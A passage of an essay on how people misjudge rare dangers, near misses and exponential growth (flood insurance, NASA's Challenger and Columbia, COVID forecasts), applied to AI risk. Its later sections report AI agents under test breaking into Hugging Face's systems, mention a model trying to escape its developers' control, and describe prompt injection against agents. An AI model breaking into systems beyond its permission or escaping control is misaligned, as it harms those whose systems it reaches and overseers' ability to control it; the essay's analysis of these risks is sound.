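Wulff and colleagues had enough data for a better test, using only the cases in which a person's draws happened to match the true odds closely. The gap remained in five of the six problems they could examine this way. Other researchers had made people draw large samples or had arranged the draws to match the odds. They mostly found a gap too, but its size ranged from 3.5 to 26 points.

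The remaining gap is harder to interpret, because it could arise if people who have seen the rare event give it too little weight or if people who read the odds give it too much. The evidence that people neglect dangers absent from their own samples is therefore stronger than the evidence that they neglect dangers they have experienced.

One possible reason for real underweighting is that people give most weight to their latest draws, which are unlikely to include a rare event. In Haifa, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of final choices and the first half only 59 per cent. But of 21 studies that looked for this recency effect, 10 found it, nine found no effect and two found the opposite. Wulff and colleagues found that it depended on whether people could decide when to stop drawing. This could be because people stop once a run of draws convinces them. Their latest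 draws would then agree with their choice even if they had weighed every draw equally.

### What comes easily to mind

People can also underestimate a danger without sampling anything. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. This mental shortcut is called the availability heuristic. It often works because common things tend to come to mind easily, but other things also affect how easily examples come to mind. For instance, most people find it easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K as the third letter, so if they judge by ease, the first kind will seem more common whether or not it is. In experiments with 877 people, Tversky and Kahneman found such errors in judgements about words, combinations and repeated events.

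A kind of disaster seems unlikely when no example of it comes to mind. A small sample of personal experience has the same effect, but people also remember news reports, films and other people's stories. Someone who has taken hundreds of safe flights can still picture a plane crash, so availability (how easily examples come to mind) can also make a risk seem larger than it is.

### Flood insurance

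Floods are a good test of these ideas because homeowners do not have to rely on their own experience. Most American communities have decades of flood records, and detailed maps show where each property lies relative to the flood plain. Ordinary home insurance excludes flooding, so owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price, which hardly changes after a flood.

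The economist Justin Gallagher studied how many people bought flood insurance across the United States between 1980 and 2007. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2013), he found no trend in the number of policies per person in the years before a flood. In the year after a flood, the number was 9 per cent higher than in the year before it. The increase then shrank, and after nine years it was no longer detectable.

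A "100-year" flood plain has at least a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year. If the chance is exactly 1 per cent, a person who has lived there for 20 years has an 82 per cent chance of never having seen a flood, the same as the chance of missing the rare outcome in 20 draws from the dangerous button. Neighbours can't easily correct one another's impressions, because a flood hits them together and a whole street may have gone without one.

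Gallagher also looked at communities that had stayed dry but received the same local television stations as a flooded one. Flood insurance purchases there rose by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. Local stations ran more than three times as many stories about large floods in areas that had one that year as in areas that did not. The viewers had experienced no new flood themselves, so availability can explain why they bought insurance, but a theory based only on personal experience cannot. The increase was no larger among viewers who lived near the flood, or whose county had a flood history like that of the flooded one, which suggests that they were responding more to being reminded of floods than to how relevant the flood was to their own risk.

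Many owners also cancel their insurance after several years without a claim, Howard Kunreuther of the Wharton School found, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2013). *Policy tenure under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2012) puts the median life of new policies from 2001 to 2009 at two to four years. In Georgia, purchases of flood insurance rose after floods and soon fell back, according to *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014).

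Some of this decline may occur because people sell their houses to newcomers who don't know that the street flooded six years ago. Gallagher could not separate this explanation from forgetting with his data. The increase in purchases faded faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers played a part, but counties with high and low migration did not differ clearly. A model in which residents knew the whole flood history and weighed every year equally fitted the purchases badly. He got a better fit by assuming that residents discounted old floods or knew only of floods since their arrival. In a later summary, Gallagher (2014) concluded that homeowners struggle to use information from many years ago, even though the risk maps include it.

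Dropping a policy can also be sensible. Most owners paid 30 to 40 per cent more for insurance than their expected flood damage, so a person who could afford the loss might reasonably go without. Owners also take some account of the flood maps. Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* reports that about 72 per cent of policies held for over ten years were in high-hazard zones, compared with half of those for properties bought in 2012. This is partly because the law requires many owners in those zones to have insurance.

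### Why climate change did not frighten people

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Elke Weber (2006) used research on experience and description to explain why the public worried so much less about global warming than climate scientists did. She argued that people take precautions when they feel worried, and that bad experiences worry them far more than statistics do. In 2006, people in many regions had not yet noticed serious harm from warming. Even farmers and fishermen, whose living depends on the weather, might not have seen enough of it to become alarmed. Climate scientists had seen the changes firsthand in the Arctic and the Pacific islands, and their training had taught them to trust statistics and models.

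Weber also cited Paul Slovic and other psychologists, who had found that people most fear hazards that seem uncontrollable and catastrophic, a quality they called dread, and hazards that are new and poorly understood. Someone who imagines climate change as a slow rise in temperature may find it neither dreadful nor strange, and may suppose that she could always move from Miami to Vancouver. The name of a hazard can affect how much people fear it, too. Reports of "mad cow disease" caused more fear than reports that used the disease's scientific name.

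This explanation is plausible, but Weber based it on research on other choices and did not test it directly against other explanations. People may have worried less because the worst effects were decades away, or because they did not trust the scientists. Weber discussed the delay, and in *What shapes perceptions of climate change?* (2010) she named lack of trust as another obstacle. Dutt and Gonzalez tested delay with choices modelled on climate risks. People took more risks when the harm would come late than when it would come early, but this effect was absent when they learned about the harm from experience. So when people know a danger only from description, its distance in time may be a large part of why they stay calm.

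### When people worry too much

Weber's account implies that people worry too little about a rare disaster on average, but too much just after one has happened. Extra weight on recent experience would explain both, since that experience rarely includes a disaster unless one has just occurred.

The flood figures fit this pattern, because purchases jumped even though one more flood adds very little to decades of records. It is less clear that the jump was an overreaction. If too few people had insurance beforehand, a fright may have brought the number closer to a sensible level. Gallagher thought that more owners should probably have been insured, but he suspected that some bought too much because they responded so strongly to floods that were weak evidence about their own risk. A strong memory of disaster can also be useful. Some countries that had lived through SARS, for example, acted early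 against COVID-19.

People also react differently to odds they have only read about. In the Haifa experiment, most of those who read about the 32-point loss paid to avoid it. Many people who have never been near a nuclear accident are afraid of one. Yet property owners on flood plains often ignore a danger that official maps describe in detail, even when flood insurance is subsidised. Weber suggested that how much people dread a small risk might determine whether they exaggerate or dismiss it, but she offered this as a hypothesis for others to investigate. Without a rule like this, the theory can't predict which reaction people will have, although it can explain either one afterwards.

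### What this predicts about AI

Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so everyone who knows of the danger knows it from description. On a simple reading of the experiments, we would therefore expect people to worry too much about it, not to infer from AI's past harmlessness that it will stay harmless.

There are two reasons to doubt that simple reading. First, laboratory descriptions list every outcome with its exact odds, and nobody disputes them. Descriptions of AI catastrophe are vague about what would happen, and public figures disagree widely about how likely it is. Second, and more importantly, people have plenty of experience with AI itself. Someone who uses a chatbot every day remembers hundreds of harmless uses, much as the doctor remembers all those healthy children. Weber notes that daily exposure to a risk makes it seem smaller. If experience influences people more than warnings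 do, regular users who have come to no harm should worry less about catastrophe than people who have heard the same warnings but seldom use AI. If a survey found this, researchers would still have to rule out the possibility that people avoid AI because they fear it.

In the button experiments, a student who never drew the 32-point loss did not know that it existed, whereas anyone who has heard the warnings about AI knows that a catastrophe is at least conceivable. Floods are a closer comparison, because homeowners know that floods happen and can look up the risk. They still buy less flood insurance as time passes after a flood.

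With most dangers, people can make up for small samples by pooling them. If 1,000 people each press the dangerous button 20 times, together they will see the 1 per cent event about 200 times, and pooling their results will give a good estimate. This does not work for a catastrophe that would affect everyone at once, because everyone has lived through the same four years.

Other influences push towards fear. An AI catastrophe would be uncontrollable, new and very large, the features that Slovic found frighten people most, and decades of films have made it easy to picture. The theory therefore does not predict whether people will worry too much or too little about AI overall. It more firmly predicts that worry will rise after a widely reported accident, spread to people whom the accident did not affect, and fade over the following years if nothing similar happens. Worry should also depend more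 on how vivid the accident was than on what it revealed about the risk. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car could make people more afraid of losing control of AI than a laboratory test in which a model tried to escape its developers' control would.

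## Near misses and risky habits that go unpunished

A record without a catastrophe may still contain near misses, events that could have ended in serious harm but did not, partly by luck. For example, a hurricane may weaken just before it reaches a city, or a terrorist's bomb may fail to go off.

Near misses can reveal a risk long before a disaster does. Suppose a chemical plant has ten near misses a year, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of becoming a fatal accident. The plant has a 60 per cent chance of getting through the year without a death. A manager who counts only deaths will probably see nothing wrong, but one who counts near misses can work out that the risk of a fatal accident is about 40 per cent a year. The calculation depends on knowing how often a near miss turns deadly, which may be a guess if the technology is new. Even so, near misses are some of the best evidence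 about a disaster that has never happened. But the people involved also see that nothing bad came of them, and may feel safer as a result.

### When luck looks like success

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space project. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and others that it had escaped failure only by luck. The raters judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one.

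Psychologists call this outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. It can be a sensible shortcut when nobody knows how someone reached a decision, since good decisions lead to good results more often than bad ones do. But these raters could read what the manager had done, and they knew that luck had saved the mission.

Pilots seem to make the same mistake. In an experiment covered by PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, 142 pilots read about fictional pilots who took off into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. They judged flights that ended in close calls much as they judged flights that went smoothly. One of the researchers worried that this could reinforce risky flying, though the experiment measured what pilots thought of other people's decisions, not what they would do in bad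 weather themselves.

Dillon and Tinsley also tested people's own decisions by putting them in charge of a simulated Mars rover whose wheels might fail. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risky option. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. Two people can accept the same failure rate, but the one who has heard about near misses may feel safer.

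### "It did not happen" and "it almost happened"

Expertise may not protect people from this effect. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters bought less flood insurance in a study if the scenario included a past near miss, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate from a hurricane if they had previously escaped one by chance.

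The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied reactions to several hazards, including a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. People became less cautious about the next danger if they thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but more cautious if they thought of it as one that almost happened.

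In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if it makes people think they can withstand the threat and "vulnerable" if it makes them notice how exposed they were. The same event can be either. If a few trees happen to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner might conclude that the house is in a safe place, or that only the trees saved it.

*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) describes a later experiment that compared three groups of people facing a hurricane. One group heard nothing about earlier storms, another heard about a near miss that had done no harm, and the third heard about a near miss with obvious bad effects. People who heard about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people in either of the other groups. They were no more willing to take risks in general, but they felt more optimistic.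 Optimism may explain why they took fewer precautions, although people who have decided to do nothing might also talk themselves into feeling optimistic.

Dillon believes that near misses mainly change how bad people expect a disaster to be, and have less effect on how likely they think it is. If so, repeating the odds may not help much.

Some reassurance can be reasonable. Suppose a homeowner thinks it equally likely that her house is sturdy, with a 2 per cent chance of serious damage in each hurricane, or fragile, with a 30 per cent chance. If three hurricanes hit the house and do no damage, her belief that it is fragile should fall from 50 to about 27 per cent. But if all three turned away before they reached her, they did not test the house, so her belief should stay at 50 per cent and she would be wrong to feel as reassured as if it had withstood them.

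Most of these findings come from people reading about imaginary situations, and the evidence from real life is less consistent. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha spared South Carolina and struck North Carolina. Dillon cites research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found no sign that this made South Carolinians take less notice of Hurricane Fran later that year. Research on farmers is contradictory. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a paper about agricultural students in Ireland, cites studies in which farmers became more careful after a near miss and studies in which they came to think a severe injury was less likely. It cites three studies for both findings, so those studies may have had mixed results. It also notes some evidence that any extra caution wears off.

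### How NASA got used to damaged seals

A long series of near misses can change what a whole organisation regards as safe, much as a single one can change how safe a person feels. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from safe practice because nothing has gone wrong. She developed the idea in a book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

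The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints to keep hot gas in. The designers had not expected the gas to damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had burned away part of one ring. They investigated and concluded that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal the joint. Each joint also had a second ring behind the first as a backup. It was reasonable to keep flying on these grounds, and the next shuttles came back safely.

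On later flights the damage was sometimes worse, and hot gas occasionally got past the first ring. Each time, the engineers compared the damage with what earlier flights had survived, found a reason to accept it, and so widened the range of damage they would tolerate. By 1985, NASA was accepting damage that would have alarmed the original designers.

In Vaughan's account, nobody had to break a rule for this to happen. The engineers followed NASA's procedures and recorded their reasons, and no single step was large. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, highlights two causes from her book. Knowledge was scattered among parts of the organisation that tended not to share it, and people played down or explained away unwelcome test results.

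The safe returns were also weaker evidence than they must have seemed. The shuttle programme had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. By the rule of three, that record cannot rule out a risk as high as about 12 per cent per flight. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5 per cent. The launch in January 1986 was colder than any before it, and rubber makes a poorer seal when cold. So even a much longer record of launches in mild weather would have been limited evidence that this one was safe.

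NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, when it broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003, again killing seven people. The engineer Sean Brady explains the causes in an article for Engineers Ireland. The heat shield's designers assumed that debris would never hit it, but film of earlier launches showed debris hitting it, and inspectors found the damage after the shuttles landed. NASA was concerned at first, but worried less after each safe return and eventually treated the strikes as a maintenance issue instead of a danger to the flight. On Columbia's last launch, a piece of foam the size of a briefcase came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing through the damaged area during the return.

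### Were they used to the danger, or overruled?

One objection to Vaughan's account is that some people involved in Challenger's launch had not got used to the danger. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Vice's *How mistakes were made* recounts that Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so his boss signed it instead. Another Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that people could die if the seals failed. On this view, managers heard a clear warning and took the risk anyway to keep to the schedule.

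Vaughan was looking for causes beyond the schedule, and her explanation is compatible with schedule pressure. Normalisation helps explain why NASA kept flying with seals it knew were faulty, and why the engineers' warning failed to persuade people who had seen so many shuttles return. But it cannot easily explain why engineers who had seen the same returns were frightened, or why their managers had the final say. Some people have argued instead that NASA's managers understood the problem in numbers but never grasped the danger to the astronauts, which would be an extreme case of the difference between calculated and felt risk.

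Hindsight is also a problem for the theory. Brady reports that Tinsley and her colleagues found several near misses before every business failure they examined, and that people had usually ignored or misread them. But the researchers started from failures, which leaves out organisations that got used to an anomaly that really was harmless. Complicated machines constantly produce anomalies, and engineers have to accept some of them to finish anything. Few people write about the cases where this did no harm. We don't know how many there are, so it is hard to say how dangerous the habit is in general.

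Recording departures from expected performance is useful even when they cause no harm. Acceleration problems accounted for less than 10 per cent of complaints about the Toyota Camry in 2000 and almost 50 per cent in 2009, while the share for the Honda Accord typically stayed below 10 per cent. Toyota had introduced a new acceleration system in 2001, and in 2009 one of its Lexus cars accelerated out of control and crashed, killing people. Publicity about the crash may have inflated the final figure, and complaints alone cannot show what was wrong with the cars. But the rising share was a good reason to investigate, and people could have noticed it before anyone died. The French nuclear operator Électricité de France similarly tracks anything even slightly out of the ordinary at its plants, investigates it quickly and reports it publicly.

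### Trusting AI agents because it worked last time

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, such as sending emails or changing files. In his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies are getting used to trusting these agents, just as NASA got used to damaged seals. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the essay at length and agrees with it.

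Rehberger starts by arguing that language models are unreliable, because they do not always follow instructions and can lose track of their task. They are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Yet companies increasingly let agents take important actions without anyone checking. Usually this goes well, so they relax further, and some stop human checks entirely. Although judging these risks is part of their job, they infer security from past harmlessness and, in Rehberger's words, "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

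Even a careful person could stop checking an AI agent after a run of good luck. Suppose an agent asks its user to approve every action, and 1 action in 1,000 would do serious damage. The user has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no harmful action in the first 500. If she sees none, the checking will by then seem like a waste of time. If she turns it off and the agent takes another 10,000 actions, she should expect about ten of them to do serious damage. She was never lazy or foolish, because the first 500 actions happened to be harmless and gave her no reason to doubt the agent.

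An O-ring fails for physical reasons, and engineers can test it under the conditions that matter. An agent may also face an attacker, who chooses when to act and has little reason to target an agent that can do nothing valuable. If a company gives that agent access to payments or customer records because no one has attacked it, an attack becomes more worthwhile and therefore more likely.

Vaughan's idea does not fit AI perfectly, though. NASA had written down how the seals should behave, so people could later see how far it had departed from its own standard. Many companies that use agents have never set a standard for when to trust them, so it is hard to say they have drifted from one. Rehberger can answer that computer security has long had the relevant standard, which is that a program should not act on untrusted input without checks. But he says little, at least in the passages Willison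 quotes, about when it is right to relax. Checking every action takes time, and people who have to approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. If an agent is sorting holiday photographs and the user can undo its mistakes, it is sensible to let it work alone. The argument is much stronger for agents that can move money, delete records or reach other people's computers.

Willison wondered whether anyone would take prompt injection seriously without headline-grabbing cases of real economic harm. His worry assumes that a bad enough incident would change people's minds. The experiments on near misses suggest that whether it does will depend on how people explain the incident afterwards.

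### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was an actual breach for Hugging Face, but it was a near miss with catastrophe only if the agents could plausibly have done something far worse and luck helped to prevent it. The event can be worrying even if civilisation was never in danger, because the same kind of failure might matter much more with more capable agents.

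In Dillon's terms, people can read the event as a resilient near miss, because it was caught and people could respond, or as a vulnerable one, because a test should never have reached another company's systems. Both points can be right, so repeating one of them doesn't settle the disagreement.

It would be more useful to ask why the damage stopped where it did. If a safeguard designed to stop the agents did so, the incident is some evidence that the safeguard works. If they stopped because they had no further use for Hugging Face's systems, or because someone happened to notice them, the limited damage is little evidence of what would happen next time.

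A developer who says that an incident did little harm may be right, and it would be misleading to call a limited intrusion a disaster. But the size of the harm only shows what the agents did on that occasion. NASA also had accurate records of how little damage foam had done to its shuttles before the loss of Columbia in 2003. To show that the risk is small, the developer would also have to explain what limited the harm and why the same thing would limit it again with a more capable model.

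If a company pauses its work after such an incident, it presumably sees some danger, since pausing costs money and helps its competitors. Its reason for starting again matters more. It has learned something if it has found the cause, fixed it and tested the repair. But if it starts again because several weeks have passed without trouble, it has a longer clean record and almost no new evidence, because agents that are not running cannot break into anything.

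Normalisation of deviance can only be seen across a series of incidents. The warning sign would be a change in how developers classify them. Suppose a company halts everything the first time an agent reaches a system it should not have touched, adds an extra review the second time, and by the fifth time mentions it only in a list of known quirks. Unless the company had found a way to limit the damage in the meantime, it would be repeating what NASA did when it reclassified foam strikes as a maintenance issue. A rise in reported incidents would be much harder to interpret, because agents could be getting more dangerous or people could be getting better at noticing and admitting mistakes.

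NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders put more emphasis on safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed a project's significance, according to a study coauthored by Peter Madsen and described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. The finding does not show that those projects had fewer accidents, since people must also act on the near misses they recognise. People who build advanced AI generally believe that their work is hugely significant, which should help them notice their own near misses, but competition gives their leaders a strong reason to emphasise speed.

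## How people misjudge compounding growth and slow change

Near misses are a good guide to a constant danger but less useful for a growing one, because last year's incidents happened with last year's technology. A rising hazard rate can look constant for years, so people need some idea of how fast the technology is changing. Experiments suggest that they usually underestimate this.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor per period. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every four months. Two years contain six such periods, so it reaches

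2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64.

A quantity that doubles every four months grows from 1 to 64 in two years. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first four months, and assumes it will keep adding 1 every four months, expects it to reach only 7. After eight months her forecast is still close, at 3 when the true figure is 4. But about half of the two-year rise comes in the last four months, so she discovers most of her mistake only then.

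### What people guess

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria published what appears to be the first experiment on the bias. They described people's forecasts with a formula. If a quantity grows by a factor g in each period, people forecast roughly as if the factor were g to the power β, where β lies between 0 and 1. A β of 1 gives a correct forecast. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, β was typically below 0.2. Since 2 to the power 0.2 is about 1.15, a person with a β of 0.2 treats something that doubles each period as if it grew by 15 per cent. After six periods the quantity has grown 64-fold, but this person expects it to have grown 2.3-fold, which is even less than the 7-fold growth that a straight-line forecast would give.

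People did no better when they saw more of the series, as the article's title states. If this holds outside the laboratory, watching a trend for longer will not by itself help people predict where it is going.

The direction of the series matters more. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made considerably smaller errors when the numbers fell than when they rose. Population growth, for example, can be shown as a rising number of people per square kilometre or a falling amount of land per person. When the falling series was shown as numbers, about a quarter of participants met the statistical standard. So at least some people can judge compounding well when it is presented in a suitable form.

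In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) judged a seminal and still heavily cited experiment on how people underestimate exponential growth to be seriously flawed. He presents the case as a reminder that even experienced researchers readily make this mistake. The experiment's conclusion may still be true, so it matters whether later experiments with other designs found the same bias.

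The first wave of COVID-19 gave researchers a topical way to study how people misjudge exponential growth. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) describes an online experiment on 25 and 26 March 2020 with 227 students, most of them at Swiss universities. Students of mathematics, physics and similar subjects were excluded. The participants read about an imaginary country with 974 infections and guessed, without a calculator, how many it would have in 30 days. One group learned the daily growth rate, while the other learned how many days the infections took to double, which is the same information in another form.

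| Question | True answer | Median guess from growth rates | Median guess from doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections after 30 days, growing 9% a day (doubling every 8 days) | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Infections after 30 days, growing 26% a day (doubling every 3 days) | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Infections avoided by slowing the faster outbreak to the slower rate | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

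For the faster outbreak, 90 per cent of the students who learned the growth rate guessed too low, compared with 67 per cent of those who learned the doubling time. A student who added the first day's new infections, about 253, every day would have reached a total of roughly 8,600. The median guess was 15,000, so the typical student allowed for very little compounding.

Knowing about the bias did not protect them. At the end, over 80 per cent of the students in each group said most of the others had probably guessed too low. Schonger and Sele compare the bias to an optical illusion, which people still see after they have recognised it. They recommend arithmetic instead of intuition. Dividing 72 by the growth rate in per cent gives the approximate doubling time, so something that grows by 9 per cent a day doubles in about eight days. Exponential growth can also be slow. By the same rule, savings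 that earn 2 per cent a year take about 36 years to double. People who think exponential growth is always rapid may fail to recognise it in its early stages, when the numbers are small and rise slowly.

Students did worst on the last question in the table. Many gave a figure lower than the difference between their own guesses for the two outbreaks, so they made another mistake besides underestimating the growth. Anyone who reasons this way will also undervalue precautions that slow a growing danger.

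### Forecasts from real case numbers

In a real epidemic, nobody tells people the growth rate. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, recruited 334 people from 43 countries through a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw three weeks of actual case numbers from an unnamed country (Germany, the United States, France or Spain) and predicted the next two weeks, with a bonus for predictions within 5 per cent of the truth.

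For the early phase of the outbreaks, actual cases averaged 1,540 in the fourth week and 9,189 in the fifth, while the median predictions were 521 and 1,081. For the later phase, actual cases averaged 17,450 and 55,934, while the median predictions were 9,500 and 18,000. Participants' predictions were closer to a straight line than to the real curve, though they were not simply linear. People with a university degree did somewhat worse than those without one.

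Participants who underestimated the growth more also reported staying at home less and taking less care to avoid gatherings. But they reported wearing masks more often, possibly because they went out more and so needed them more. The study measured the bias and the behaviour at the same time, so it cannot show that the bias caused the behaviour. People who did not want to stay at home might have preferred a low forecast.

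Part of the shortfall may be a selection effect rather than bias. Banerjee and colleagues chose the four countries because the virus had hit them hard by 21 March. A person who saw only three weeks of small numbers could not have known that the country would be among the worst affected, and a sensible forecast across all the countries with similar numbers might have been lower than what happened in these four. Schonger and Sele's experiment avoids this problem because their students knew the growth rate and only had to work out its consequences. Together the two experiments make a good case that people underestimate compounding, although the exact size of the error in real forecasts is uncertain.

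People misjudge growth that has already happened, too. In March 2020, for *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* notes that political decision makers underestimate exponential growth as grossly as laypeople do, and that people are overconfident about their estimates.

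### The growth of AI's abilities

Exponential growth bias makes it easier to believe premise 3 of the inference from past harmlessness, that the coming years will resemble the past ones. Someone who underestimates growth will picture the AI of two years from now as a slightly better version of today's, and will see no reason to doubt that today's record of harmlessness applies to it.

The best-known figures on AI's growth come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. This is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every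 five months. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the time horizon of the best AI systems had recently been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the best system had half of today's time horizon four months ago and a sixty-fourth of it two years ago. So only the last four months of AI's clean record come from a time when any system had even half of today's time horizon. Those months do contain more experience than any four months in 2023, because more people use AI now.

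The bias can also lead people who accept that a danger is real to think it is further away than it is. Suppose a dangerous project would take a skilled person 256 hours, or a little over six weeks of full-time work, and the best system today has a time horizon of 16 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 256 hours after four doublings, in 16 months. Someone who assumes it grows by 16 hours every four months will expect this to take five years. She may agree that such a system would need strong safeguards and still think there is plenty of time to design them.

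But people who know about the bias can err in the other direction, because a forecast of compounding growth is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's January estimates of the doubling time were 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019. Over two years, the shorter doubling time implies nearly 300-fold growth and the longer one about 13-fold. If the longer one turned out to be right, someone who had naively expected sevenfold growth would be off by a factor of about two, while someone who had confidently extended the recent trend would be off by a factor of more than 20.

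Errors in measuring any single model matter much less. In March 2026 METR made a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. If the figures double every four months, that equals less than six weeks of growth.

### Growth that levels off

The most common reply is that exponential growth doesn't last. A virus runs out of people to infect, and AI companies could run short of money, electricity, chips or useful data. Schonger and Sele agree that most or all exponential processes run up against some limit. They write that over the long run it may be better to use a logistic curve, which starts out like exponential growth and then flattens.

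The table compares the quantity from the opening example with one that begins in the same way but levels off at 100.

| Time | Keeps doubling every four months | Levels off at 100 | Adds 1 every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 8 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 2 years | 64 | 39 | 7 |
| 3 years | 512 | 84 | 10 |

After a year, a person could hardly tell from the figures whether a limit existed. After three years, the exponential forecast is about six times too high, but the straight-line forecast is about eight times too low. A sceptic therefore has to argue that the limit is near, not just that growth will level off. If the limit were 10 instead of 100, the quantity would be about 9 after two years, and the straight-line forecast of 7 would be quite good. Arguing that the limit is near requires evidence about chips, data and training methods, because the shape of the curve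 so far can't reveal where the limit is.

Measured progress can also level off because the test has no harder tasks left. A model cannot score more than 100 per cent, however capable it becomes. METR has a similar problem with its time horizons, and in May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If its figures stopped rising there, someone who looked only at the graph might wrongly conclude that AI had stopped improving.

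### The dispute over METR's measure

Some critics think the graph means little. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay published soon after OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis attacked METR's choice of what to measure. They praised the tasks, which METR's experts had carefully written and checked, and thought the technical report mostly responsible. But they objected to how METR turned the results into a single number, and to the forecasts that people on social media drew from it.

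Marcus and Davis mainly object that the time people need for a task depends on many things unrelated to how hard it is for a computer. Counting the words in a passage takes longer if the passage is longer. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for years, so it is not obvious where songwriting should go on METR's scale. Marcus and Davis suspected that one reasonable set of tasks would give GPT-4 a time horizon of 30 seconds and another would give it 20 minutes.

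This is a strong objection to treating a time horizon as a fact about AI in general. The two figures for GPT-4 differ by a factor of 40, which is equivalent to 21 months of growth if the horizon doubles every four months. Anyone who predicts when AI will master month-long projects should allow for at least that much uncertainty.

This objection is weaker against the claim that AI is improving exponentially. If a different set of tasks multiplied every model's time horizon by 40, the graph would move upwards but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if the multiplier differed between generations of models. That could well happen, because Marcus and Davis suspected that companies had recently added a lot of training data aimed at software tests, which would make progress in software look faster than progress elsewhere. Since METR had looked only at software,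 its graph could not show how fast AI was improving at anything else.

Marcus and Davis were sceptical about predictions for the following year, but METR's figures have since risen about sevenfold. In the graph they criticised, o3 had a time horizon of 1.7 hours, and ten months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR revised its tests in between, so the two numbers are not exactly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain most of the increase. This is evidence against the view that the trend would stop in 2025, but not against the complaint that the trend measures the wrong thing.

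Some of METR's own work suggests caution, because one measure of a technology can grow very quickly while the thing people care about grows more slowly. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, that the software's maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the solutions by recent AI agents that passed a standard test of programming ability. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa considers Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what an individual researcher there achieves. A doubling is a big change, but it is much less than eightfold.

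### Why growing ability is not the same as growing harm

The comparison with epidemics is limited because more infections mean more harm, whereas a longer time horizon means only that AI systems can complete longer tasks. If AI systems can complete software tasks that are 64 times longer than before, they are not necessarily 64 times more likely to cause a catastrophe, or even more likely to cause one at all.

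The hazard rate could stay near zero as long as AI lacks something else that a catastrophe requires, such as access to a laboratory or a reason to act against its developers. It could also fall, since a system that is better at finding software flaws helps attackers break in but also helps owners repair the flaws first. Or it could rise suddenly at a threshold, even if ability has grown smoothly. The growth figures alone do not show which will happen.

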